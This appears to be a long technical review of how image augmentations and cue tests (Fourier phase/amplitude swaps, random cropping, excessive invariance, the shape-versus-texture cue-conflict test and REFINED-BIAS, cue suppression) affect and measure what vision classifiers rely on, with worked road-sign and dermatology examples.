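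In their first experiment, they trained and tested models on pictures that kept a single cue. To keep only colour, for example, they scrambled each picture's pixels. This addresses the question of labels more directly than testing an ordinary model on altered images, because it measures how much information about the class the altered picture still contains. Colour was the most useful single cue in both collections. Shape was more useful than texture in the small collection but less useful in the large one. However, removing colour while keeping the other two cues did less harm than this ranking suggests, perhaps because shape and texture are especially informative together.

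In their second experiment, Lucieri and colleagues altered the waves in an image's Fourier transform. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its stripes fall). Phase mainly carries edges and outlines, while amplitude carries much of the colour. An existing augmentation gives an image the amplitudes of another image and keeps the original label, which implies that the phase determines the class. They compared it with a reversed version, in which the label comes from the image that supplied the amplitudes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Imagenette and Imagewoof are small subsets of ImageNet.

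| Data set | Ordinary training | Label follows phase | Label follows amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| D7P, two classes | 82.0 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| ISIC, two classes | 88.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| D7P, five classes | 69.1 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| ISIC, eight classes | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| Imagenette | 97.8 | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| Imagewoof | 92.5 | 91.5 | 91.9 |

The push towards shape lowered accuracy on three of the four skin tasks, by as much as three points. It also lowered accuracy on the photographs by about one point, so not all of the loss is specific to skin. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, since only the two losses on the small collection were significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. Lucieri and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test images, whereas the augmentation is meant to improve robustness to unusual ones.

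Better evidence comes from models trained and tested on phase alone, with random amplitudes. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 92.0% on Imagenette, but from 85.9% to 69.3% on the eight-class skin task. Outlines and edges therefore seem less useful for diagnosis than for recognizing everyday objects, so a dermatology team should not assume that a shape-based augmentation is harmless.

### Classes that lose accuracy while the average rises

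Even within ordinary photographs, one augmentation can suit most classes and harm a few. The best-studied case is random cropping, which is used to train most modern vision models. Software cuts a random rectangle out of the picture, enlarges it to the standard size and keeps the label. The augmentation is stronger when smaller crops are allowed, and the usual minimum is 8% of the picture's area.

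Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying the minimum crop size from 100% of the picture down to 8% and averaging 20 runs at each setting. Average accuracy rose as the minimum crop size decreased, but accuracy on the class "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

A statistical test flagged 45 of the 1,000 classes as worse off at the 95% confidence level and 26 at the 99% level. If cropping made no difference to any class, chance alone would flag about 50 classes at the 95% level and 10 at the 99% level, so the count at the 99% level is more convincing. At the 95% level, the same test flagged ten classes for a vision transformer and one for a small ConvNeXt.

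The harm can also carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the trained ResNet-50 and fitted only a new final layer for 10,000 classes of plants and animals. Small crops during the original training cut accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%. A road-sign team that starts from ImageNet weights therefore depends on the cropping choices made when those weights were trained.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that the test labels exaggerate the problem. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even where several would be right. When they rescored the models with a corrected set in which people had approved every plausible label, the number of classes that lost more than four points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than eleven. Barn spider, which had been the most striking example,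 did best with the strongest cropping.

They attribute the remaining losses to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, and training on such crops labelled "car" teaches the model to call wheels cars. Accuracy then falls on "wheel", even though the faulty training images belong to "car". They sorted the main confusions of the worst-hit classes, excluding animals, into four kinds.

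| Kind of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Two names for almost the same thing | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

This also explains why an obvious remedy failed. Balestriero and colleagues had tried switching off random crops for the classes that lost accuracy, which is like leaving "wheel" images uncropped while still cropping "car" images. Kirichenko and colleagues instead looked for classes to which the model had begun to wrongly assign other images. For each of these classes, they chose the crop strength that gave the fewest false positives and false negatives combined. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

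| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 worst-hit classes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum crop of 8% for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 |
| Minimum crop of 60% for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 |
| No random crops for classes that lost accuracy | 76.1 | 43.0 |
| Adjusted crops for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7 | 56.3 |

The adjusted policy helped, but it recovered only a little under half of the accuracy that milder cropping everywhere would have restored to the worst-hit classes. It barely lowered average accuracy.

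A class can also lose accuracy when no training label is wrong. Balestriero and colleagues saw similar effects from weight decay, which penalizes large weights and doesn't change the images. Their test flagged 303 classes for ResNet-50 at the 95% level. A drop in one class is therefore a reason to inspect its augmented images, but it doesn't prove that the augmentation has changed their meaning.

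Later work examines class-level harm from other augmentations. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) studies methods that combine images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures the harm by how much augmentation widens the range of class accuracies, and reports that its remedy reduces this widening. The range is easy to compute, but it also shrinks if the best classes get worse, so engineers should check each class's accuracy too.

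### Models that ignore changes they should notice

A model can fail by keeping its answer when the content of an image has changed, although most work on robustness tries to stop answers from changing too easily. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image, using ImageNet photographs and MNIST handwritten digits, without changing a network's internal values. The altered picture can plainly show something else, unlike the metamers in the previous section, which often looked like noise to people.

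Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, connected this error to training for robustness. They looked for altered digits x′ such that

f(x′) = f(x), but f*(x′) ≠ f*(x)

with x′ close to x. In other words, the digit has changed and the model's answer hasn't. In one experiment, "close" meant that no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test digits, their software found a similar-looking digit of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards it within that limit. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand.

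Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed when at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new one. The label changed for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones.

The researchers then tested a network mathematically guaranteed to classify 87% of the test digits correctly after any change within the 0.4 limit, provided the original label was still right. The network kept the original label for 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits, but it agreed with the human participants on only 63 of them, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was sound, but the assumption that a change of this size leaves the digit's identity intact was wrong.

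Networks trained to resist larger changes agreed less often with people about the altered digits. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training, which preserve a digit's identity, improved agreement, but it remained lower than for a network with no special training. Handwritten digits are much simpler than photographs, and Tramèr and colleagues chose them because networks could not yet resist large changes on harder tasks. They expect the same problem on other tasks, particularly with small objects, which a modest change in pixels can erase.

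Tramèr and colleagues prove that there is no easy formula for how much an image can change while keeping its label. They consider a measure of distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Anyone who had it could classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing the measure is as hard as solving the original task. In practice, someone has to look at the altered pictures to check that their labels still fit.

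### Checking labels with people

The experiment with forty labellers can be adapted to set the range of an augmentation before training:

1. Choose clean images from every class and alter each at several strengths, going well beyond the strongest setting planned for training.
2. Ask people who know the classes to label the images, and let them answer "can't tell". Show each person only one version of any image, as Burgert and colleagues did in their own study of human vision, so that nobody recognises a ruined picture from an earlier, clearer copy. Set no time limit, because the aim is to find the correct label rather than to test quick recognition.
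3. For each class k and strength s, compute the agreement

   a_k(s) = the share of answers that match the original label

   and record what the other labellers answered.
4. Find the strength at which agreement drops below a threshold fixed in advance, and keep the augmentation below it.

Agreement among 70 per cent of people is a sensible threshold for deciding that a digit has become another digit, but it is too lenient for training labels, because it would accept images that three in ten people read differently. Ninety per cent seems more reasonable, and every unaltered digit in the study by Tramèr and colleagues reached that level.

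The following invented results are for road signs partly covered by a branch, with agreement in per cent.

| Sign | 10% covered | 30% covered | 50% covered | 70% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 100 | 98 | 93 | 74 |
| Keep right | 99 | 94 | 77 | 48 |
| Speed limit 80 | 99 | 87 | 60 | 31 |

With a threshold of 90%, the branch may cover half of a stop sign, 30% of a keep-right sign and only 10% of the speed limit sign. The average over the three signs would have been 93% at 30% coverage, so the engineers would have allowed too much coverage of the speed limit sign. All eight speed limits in the German benchmark end in zero, so if a branch hides the first digit or a tight crop removes it, the picture could belong to any of several classes, as in the car and wheel problem.

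If most labellers choose "can't tell", the physical sign may still be valid, but the picture no longer shows which sign it is, and a model trained on it can learn little except to guess from the background. If they confidently name another sign, perhaps because mud has turned a 3 into an 8, the training label is false. Images relabelled this way can help identify models that miss real changes.

An image is either mirrored or not, so each class needs only a yes-or-no decision about whether mirroring preserves the label. The German priority-road sign, a yellow diamond, looks the same when mirrored and keeps its meaning, but a mirrored keep-right sign means "keep left". Flipping every image without changing the labels therefore adds wrong labels to the training set. Engineers can use the flipped keep-right sign if they relabel it "keep left". Labellers might well recognise a mirrored speed limit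 of 80, but no road has such a sign, so there is no reason to train on it. Labellers who don't know the signs could agree on a wrong answer, so someone should check these decisions against traffic law.

The cost of testing one variation is manageable. Ten images for each of the 43 classes at six strengths make 2,580 pictures. Five labels for each picture make 12,900 answers, or 129 people labelling 100 pictures each, as in the digit study. A team with less money could start with the classes that differ by a single digit or arrow.

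Human labellers won't catch every problem, because a model may confuse classes that no person would, such as bath towels and pillows. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class, counting both the images of each class that are mislabelled and the other images that are wrongly given its label. For the road-sign classifier, this would show whether heavy cropping has made the model label other speed-limit signs as 80, even if its accuracy on 80 signs has gone up.

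## Testing which cue wins when shape and texture disagree

Dirt changes the surface of a stop sign but not its outline or label, so whether dirty copies belong in the training set depends on how strongly the classifier responds to surfaces. This is hard to measure with ordinary photographs because the right shape and the right texture appear together. A photograph of a cat has a cat's outline and a cat's fur, and a network could use either to classify it correctly. The cue-conflict test separates the two by giving an image the shape of one class and the texture of another, then recording which class the network predicts.

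Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They had first turned photographs into black silhouettes and edge drawings, which CNNs recognised much less often than people did. But the networks might have failed only because drawings look so unlike training photographs. The team therefore wanted pictures with natural-looking detail in which shape and texture disagreed.

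### How the test works

The test uses 16 everyday categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). For each category, Geirhos and colleagues collected ten photographs of a single object on a white background and three pictures of a texture. An animal's texture picture shows a patch of skin or fur. A bottle has no such surface, so its texture picture shows many bottles side by side. The team replaced any photograph or texture picture that any of the study's four networks misclassified.

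Style transfer then combines an object picture with a texture picture. The method relies on a network already trained on photographs. Write F_k(p) for the value of that network's filter k at position p in the image. To keep the object's shape, the software matches these values position by position in one of the network's deeper layers. To copy the texture, it matches the sums

G_kl = Σ_p F_k(p) · F_l(p)

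for every pair of filters k and l. Because each sum runs over all positions, it records which features occur together but not where they occur. The software adjusts the pixels of a new image until both matches are reasonably close, and the result might be a cat's outline covered in elephant skin.

The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 pairs. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, five for each combination of the 16 shape categories and 16 texture categories. They excluded 80 of these from the analysis because the shape and texture belong to the same category and so don't conflict.

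Ten people each classified all 1,280 images in a 47-minute session. In every trial they looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then at the image for 200 milliseconds, then at random noise for another 200. The noise cuts short the brain's further processing of the image, which makes for a fairer comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. They were told to guess if unsure and that there was no right or wrong answer.

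The networks choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to match those classes to the 16 categories. "Tabby cat", for example, counts as "cat". Many ImageNet classes, such as rabbits, belong to none of the 16. The usual software for the test ignores these classes and takes the network's best answer among the 16 categories. *The Shape of Events* (2026) still scores nine ResNet-34 networks this way.

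The result is a single number:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Here n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape category, and n_texture is the number that match the texture category. Shape bias excludes answers that match neither. If a network gives 300 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 300 others, its shape bias is 300/900, or 0.33, which leaves out a quarter of its answers.

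People scored 0.96. The four CNNs scored 0.43 (AlexNet), 0.31 (GoogLeNet), 0.22 (ResNet-50) and 0.17 (VGG-16). Larger and smaller CNNs gave similar results, as did a network trained on a different photograph collection.

As a control, Geirhos and colleagues told ten other participants to ignore the texture and click on the shape, and their answers were almost the same as those given under neutral instructions. Ten more participants were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. In another control, the team cut object silhouettes out of texture pictures instead of using style transfer. People again preferred shape, but the CNNs' preference for texture was less pronounced. Geirhos and colleagues consider these images harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less clearly.

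### Scores of later models

Most networks still score far below people. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports typical scores of 0.2 to 0.4 for networks, whatever their design or training data, and about 0.90 for four-year-old children.

Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images that started out blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became clearer, to imitate how a child's eyesight develops. Its shape bias reached 0.94 with a small training set and 0.90 with a larger one, compared with 0.32 and 0.34 for networks with ordinary training. A network trained with a milder version of the method reached 0.70 on the larger set and was two points more accurate than the ordinary network. Lu and colleagues report that their best networks had a higher shape bias than every other model they tested,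 including several large vision-language models of the time. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.22 to 0.81 by training it on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models, which learn to produce images as well as label them, rely more on shape than traditional CNNs do. It also finds that the balance between shape and texture varies considerably between object categories, which averages conceal.

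There are several reasons to doubt that the score measures what its name suggests, so a higher score may not be progress, although researchers often treat it that way. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), for instance, counts a higher score as closer agreement with human behaviour, with 0.96 as the human value.

### What the ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give a simple example. One model names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2%. Another names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Their scores are

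0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8 and 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 0.8

The first model recognises almost nothing, yet the two models have the same score. The first model's score is also less certain, because only 120 of the 1,200 conflict images contribute to it. Even if one treats the images as independent, its margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 for the other model.

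A model that guesses at random among the 16 categories has an expected shape bias of 0.5, because it matches the shape in one image out of 16 and the texture equally often. That is higher than the score of any CNN in the original experiment.

The score can also rise without any improvement in shape recognition. Suppose a network's answer matches the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 60%, for a score of 0.25. If a change in training reduces texture answers to 10% and leaves shape answers at 20%, the score rises to 0.67. Kim and colleagues may have found a real case when they reduced the number of bits used to store each weight in several ResNets from 32 down to 2. The networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their shape bias on the conflict images went up.

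Anyone who runs the test can easily avoid this problem by reporting the shares of answers that match the shape, the texture and neither.

### What counts as texture

Separate shares would not help if the texture pictures contain more than texture. Burgert and colleagues point to a conflict image that combines a boat's shape with a chair's "texture", in which chair contours are still visible. Style transfer also copies colour. A network that classifies this image as a chair may therefore have detected a chair leg or the colour of the wood, and the test would count either as a preference for texture.

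Geirhos and colleagues knew that their textures contained small shapes. They defined a texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, which includes a crowd of bottles even though each bottle has an outline. The definition is reasonable, but a network that relies on texture in this sense may be responding to small contours. If it is, augmenting its training data with new surface patterns may change little.

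Kim and colleagues tested for this kind of leakage statistically by comparing how well networks recognised each class in the conflict images with how well they recognised it in silhouettes and edge drawings. Recognition of the shape cue correlated with recognition of edge drawings but hardly at all with recognition of silhouettes, so style transfer seems to preserve local contours better than overall outlines. Recognition of the texture cue also correlated with recognition of pure shapes, which it should not do if the cue contained only texture. This correlation agrees with what one can see in the pictures, but it doesn't prove leakage, since some classes may be easier to recognise in any form.

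### Texture in the background

Style transfer applies texture to the whole image, so an airplane with clock texture has clocks in the sky behind it as well as on its wings. CNNs combine evidence from every part of an image, so Burgert and colleagues argue that the texture class has an unfair advantage, because its evidence covers far more of the image.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on the original conflict images and on a version with the texture masked out everywhere except on the object. They also adjusted the score for each model's basic accuracy on shapes. Shape bias rose substantially and consistently across the models, although the models had not changed. The gain was about as large as the gain from training on repainted photographs.

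Some of that gain may instead come from the empty background making the object's outline easier to find, so masking could strengthen the shape cue as well as weaken the texture cue. In either case, a large part of a model's score depends on how the experimenters treated the background. The weaker texture preference in the original silhouette control, where texture also covered only the object, was an early sign of this.

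Mud and peeling paint cover the face of a road sign but not the trees and sky around it, so a conflict test that puts texture across the whole image would probably exaggerate how easily a worn surface could mislead a road-sign classifier.

### The human score

The gap between people and networks also depends on how the experimenters tested people. Participants in the original study answered by clicking icons that showed the categories as silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues suggest that this encouraged people to match outlines, especially when they were unsure. In their own human study, which weakened cues instead of putting them in conflict, they replaced the icons with written class names and added a "not clear" button.

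None of these studies repeated the conflict test with words in place of icons, so the size of the icons' effect is unknown. The participants who tried to answer by texture still leaned towards shape, but they used the same icons, so their results can't show how large that effect is.

A bigger influence may be that many of the textures are hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. Some shapes are hard to see too. In one image with a keyboard's shape and an elephant's texture, the keyboard is barely visible, and in another, a bear's shape is hard to make out among clocks. Style transfer has no setting that guarantees an equal mixture of shape and texture, and Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for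 both people and networks.

The choice of categories contributes to the problem. Researchers originally picked these 16 for experiments on degraded images, and many are large rigid objects with distinctive outlines. Cars and boats have smooth metal surfaces that do little to identify them. Having only 48 texture pictures makes this worse, because each appears in an average of about 27 test images, and one poor choice affects all of them.

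We can estimate how much this imbalance could matter by considering a person with no preference between shape and texture, who names whichever cue is recognisable and chooses at random when both are. If recognition rates are 78% for shape and 42% for texture, and the two are independent, this person would have a shape bias of about 0.71. The measured value of 0.96 is well above that, so people probably do favour shape in these images. But a large part of its distance from 0.5 could come from the images rather than from people's preference.

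### Restricting the permitted answers

A network's top answer to a conflict image is often outside the 16 categories used for scoring. If its top three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order, the usual scoring discards "rabbit", which is not one of the 16, and records "cat". Kim and colleagues argue that this credits the network with recognising a cat when it did not.

With all ImageNet labels allowed, the tested CNNs named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither cue. With restricted labels, the figures rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture.

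Those averages would suggest a large effect on shape bias, from 0.16 to 0.40. The scores that Kim and colleagues list for individual models mostly changed less than that:

| Model | Shape bias, all labels | Shape bias, 16 categories |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 (a CNN limited to pieces 17 pixels wide) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| VGG-16 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
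| ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Restricting the labels usually moved the score towards 0.5, as would be expected if some of the forced answers are close to guesses, since guesses match shape and texture equally often. The distortion is therefore small for an ordinary ResNet-50 but large for some of the models with the most impressive scores.

Keeping the restriction is defensible when comparing networks with people, because the human participants had only 16 icons to choose from. Some might have chosen another label, such as "rabbit", if it had been available. An engineer who wants to predict how a classifier will behave once deployed should test it with all its labels, since it will use them all then.

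### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which puts only one cue in each image, so the cues never conflict. A network has to recognise shapes without texture, then textures without shape, and the two results can be compared.

Their definitions are stricter than those of the original test. Texture is a pattern that repeats consistently in patches of different sizes, as in honeycomb. Shape is geometric structure that does not repeat, including the overall outline and distinctive parts. Distinctive parts are included because an iPod and a comic book have the same rectangular outline and differ only in their details.

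Each of the 20 classes is made up of one or more ImageNet classes. Ten are easiest to recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. Each class has 300 images, for a total of 6,000. Ten images per class come from ImageNet and the rest from the web.

Software makes a shape image by finding the object in a photograph, blurring its interior to remove the surface pattern, and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. It makes a texture image by cutting patches of four sizes from inside the object, well away from the outline, and rearranging them. The researchers then discarded unsuccessful images by hand, but their main conclusions were the same without this step.

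The scoring uses a network's complete ranking of the labels. If r_i is the position of the correct label for shape image i, and there are N such images, then

shape sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_i

This is the mean reciprocal rank, and texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. If the correct label ranks first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Plain accuracy would be 0.33, because it counts only first-place labels. Kim and colleagues also compute a shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. That ratio has the same weakness as the old one, so it is only useful alongside the two separate scores.

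The comparison of the images in the two tests uses people's answers and those of CNNs trained on ImageNet. Fleiss' kappa measures how much several people agree beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | REFINED-BIAS shape | REFINED-BIAS texture | Cue-conflict shape | Cue-conflict texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
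| Correct answers from people | 99% | 87% | 78% | 42% |
| Correct answers from CNNs, all labels | 46% | 63% | 4% | 21% |

The new images are clearly easier to recognise. The human figures come from 66 volunteers for REFINED-BIAS and 22 for the older set, recruited through the team's laboratory and personal contacts, but the differences are too large for the sampling to matter much. The two cues are still not evenly matched. People do better on the shape images and CNNs do better on the texture images, so a shape preference of 0.5 is not a natural neutral point.

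### How far to trust the replacement

The two tests can give very different results for the same network. The ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training in the earlier table had a shape bias of 0.90 on the conflict images with all labels allowed, against about 0.18 for the ordinary ResNet-50. On REFINED-BIAS, its shape sensitivity was only 0.43, against 0.56 for the ordinary network, and its texture sensitivity was 0.50, against 0.57. Adversarial training had made the network worse at recognising shapes from contours alone, although an engineer who looked only at the conflict score would have concluded that it had taught the network to recognise shapes.

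Kim and colleagues checked the new test, REFINED-BIAS, on 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. They predicted that four families of training methods would raise shape preference and that adversarial training would not affect it. The REFINED-BIAS results matched all five predictions. The conflict test showed no significant change for two of the four families, a shift towards texture for another, and a large shift towards shape for adversarial training.

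This result is encouraging but somewhat circular. The predictions came from the researchers' understanding of how each training method works, and people have been wrong about that before. Two of the families also contained only three networks each. The check shows that the new test's results match what experts expected, which is weaker than showing that the test predicts how a network behaves on photographs.

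The choice of classes is a more serious limit. Kim and colleagues picked the 20 classes by hand because shape or texture is especially distinctive in each. When they repeated the check with less distinctive classes, none of the four expected increases in shape preference was statistically significant, and adversarial training appeared to have an effect after all. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. That may be right, but most classes that engineers care about are less distinctive, so the results may not carry over to them.

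Shape and texture scores also come from different classes. A network might do better on strawberries than on hourglasses because it learned strawberries better, regardless of which cues it prefers. This can distort a comparison between one network's shape score and its texture score. Comparing two networks on the same images avoids most of this problem.

Networks may also fail on white contours on a black background because such pictures are unfamiliar, which is why Geirhos and colleagues moved away from them. The CNNs' 46% accuracy suggests that the problem is smaller here but still present. Kim and colleagues add that line drawings may miss three-dimensional form and the effects of viewpoint, and that the texture images can retain some impression of shape.

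### What a conflict can establish

A well-made conflict test shows which cue dominates when two cues point to different classes, but not how much the network depends on either cue when they agree, as they do in nearly all ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues call the first preference and the second reliance. A network may follow a cue in a conflict because the cue is prominent in that image, even though it could classify other images without it.

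Suppose a classifier adds up points for each class and picks the class with the most. In a photograph of a cat, the shape adds 3 points to "cat" and the fur adds 4, while the next-highest class has 2 in total.

| Image | Points for "cat" | Points for the closest rival | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 7 | 2 | cat |
| Cat shape with elephant skin | 3 | 4 (elephant) | elephant |
| Cat with its fur smoothed away | 3 | 2 | cat |

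If every class worked like this, the classifier would have a shape bias of zero, the strongest possible texture preference, but it would lose no accuracy when the texture disappeared. With slightly different numbers, it would lose a lot of accuracy, and the conflict test would still give the same result.

The road-sign engineers mostly need to know about the last row. Dirt hides the surface of a stop sign but usually adds no evidence for another sign, so a conflict test would better suit a less common problem, such as a sticker that carries part of another sign's design. For dirt and faded paint, the engineers would learn more by weakening the surface cue on real signs and counting how many the classifier then misclassifies.

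## Testing what a model loses when one cue is removed

Cue suppression means weakening one cue in ordinary images and measuring how much accuracy a model loses. It tests how much the model relies on that cue rather than which cues it prefers. The usual measure is retained accuracy, or accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

### How the operations work

Burgert and colleagues use two operations for each of three cues. For shape, the main one is patch shuffling, which randomly rearranges squares of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 3 × 3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide and is meant to disturb global shape (the overall outline). A 6 × 6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels wide and is meant to disturb local shape (contours and parts) as well. The alternative, patch rotation, turns each square in place so that edges no longer meet.

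For texture, the main operation is the bilateral filter. It replaces each pixel p with a weighted average of its neighbours q:

x̂(p) = Σ_q w(p, q) · x(q) / Σ_q w(p, q)

w(p, q) = exp(−|p − q|² / 2σ_s²) · exp(−|x(p) − x(q)|² / 2σ_c²)

The filter gives a neighbouring pixel q a high weight when q is close to pixel p and similar to it in colour. On a patch of dirty paint, the neighbours are all fairly similar, so the filter averages the specks away. At the border between a red sign and a grey sky, the colours differ, so the weights across the border are small and the edge stays fairly sharp. Gaussian blur weights neighbours by distance alone, so it softens edges along with specks.

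For colour, greyscale conversion removes the cue entirely. Channel shuffling swaps the red, green and blue values, which might turn a red sign blue.

### Checking that each operation hits its target

An operation meant for texture could also damage shape. Burgert and colleagues therefore compared altered and original images on four measures, each of which equals 1 when nothing has changed:

- Local variance is the average variance of brightness within small windows, divided by its value in the original. It falls when fine detail disappears.
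- High-frequency energy is the share of the Fourier energy in the finer waves, again divided by its value in the original.
- Edge similarity compares maps of the edges in the two images.
- Gradient correlation measures how closely the changes in brightness from pixel to pixel match in the two images.

Local variance and high-frequency energy represent texture, and the other two measures represent shape. The table gives the average of each pair over 800 photographs.

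| Operation | Texture measures | Shape measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Patch shuffling, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The bilateral filter offers the best compromise among the smoothing methods, but by these measures it leaves about half of the texture, while patch shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Patch shuffling is therefore the stronger operation, regardless of which model is tested.

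The perfect texture scores for shuffling also slightly overstate how well it preserves texture. Shuffling creates sharp seams where unrelated squares meet, and these seams add fine detail. Burgert and colleagues cap both texture measures at 1, so the table doesn't show any added detail.

### What people and networks lost

The main experiment used 50 ImageNet photographs from each of the 16 categories in the conflict test. Each photograph had five versions: the original and four others, each with one cue weakened (global shape, local shape, texture or colour). Twenty people took part. After every hundred pictures, they had to click a particular wrong answer as an attention check, and the team excluded failed trials.

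Twelve networks classified the same pictures. For each category, the researchers summed a network's probabilities for the matching ImageNet classes and counted an answer as correct only if the total exceeded 0.5. The table covers people and six of the networks. It shows accuracy on the original pictures in one column and retained accuracy in the others.

| Observer | Original accuracy | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
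|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer CNN) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP vision transformer (trained on images with captions) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

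The standard ResNet-50 correctly named about 26% of the finely shuffled pictures, while people named about 74%. Smoothing away texture reduced the network's accuracy by only a fifth. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and that older CNNs depend mainly on local shape.

The modern training recipe trains the same network for longer and with stronger augmentation. It raised retained accuracy under fine shuffling from 0.28 to 0.62, so the weakness is not built into the architecture. Part of the gain may come from augmentations that cut up or mix images, which a later section discusses.

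### Reasons for caution

The choice of photographs favours the networks. Burgert and colleagues picked those that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and added some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens because it classified too few of those confidently. On such photographs, a ResNet-50 has more evidence than it needs, so it can lose a cue without changing its classification.

Their own analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes suggests how much this matters. Averaged over the classes, retained accuracy was 0.24 under fine shuffling, close to the 0.28 on the chosen photographs. Under the bilateral filter, which weakens texture, it was 0.62, compared with 0.80 for those photographs, so the loss nearly doubled. Some of the difference must come from the harder task, since telling dog breeds apart takes more surface detail than telling a dog from a truck. Local shape still mattered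 more than texture in 88% of the classes. Corn, zebras and spider's webs, which all have strong repeating patterns, were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

The scoring rule has a smaller effect. If a network shown a cat gives "cat" the highest probability, but only 0.45, the 0.5 threshold counts this as an error. When the researchers accepted the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50 rose from 0.28 to 0.36 under fine shuffling and ConvNeXtV2 from 0.65 to 0.75, almost level with people, but the order of the cues stayed the same.

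The seams between shuffled tiles are a more serious problem. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only the seams, two pixels wide, from a shuffled picture onto the intact original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy on the pictures with seams and 7% on the shuffled ones, so seams alone produced about half of the full loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with seams and 35% with shuffling, so seams explain little of its loss. Pasted seams also interrupt real contours a little, so ResNet-50's 46% loss is not entirely an artefact. Still, a good part of its apparent reliance on shape may be sensitivity to grid lines.

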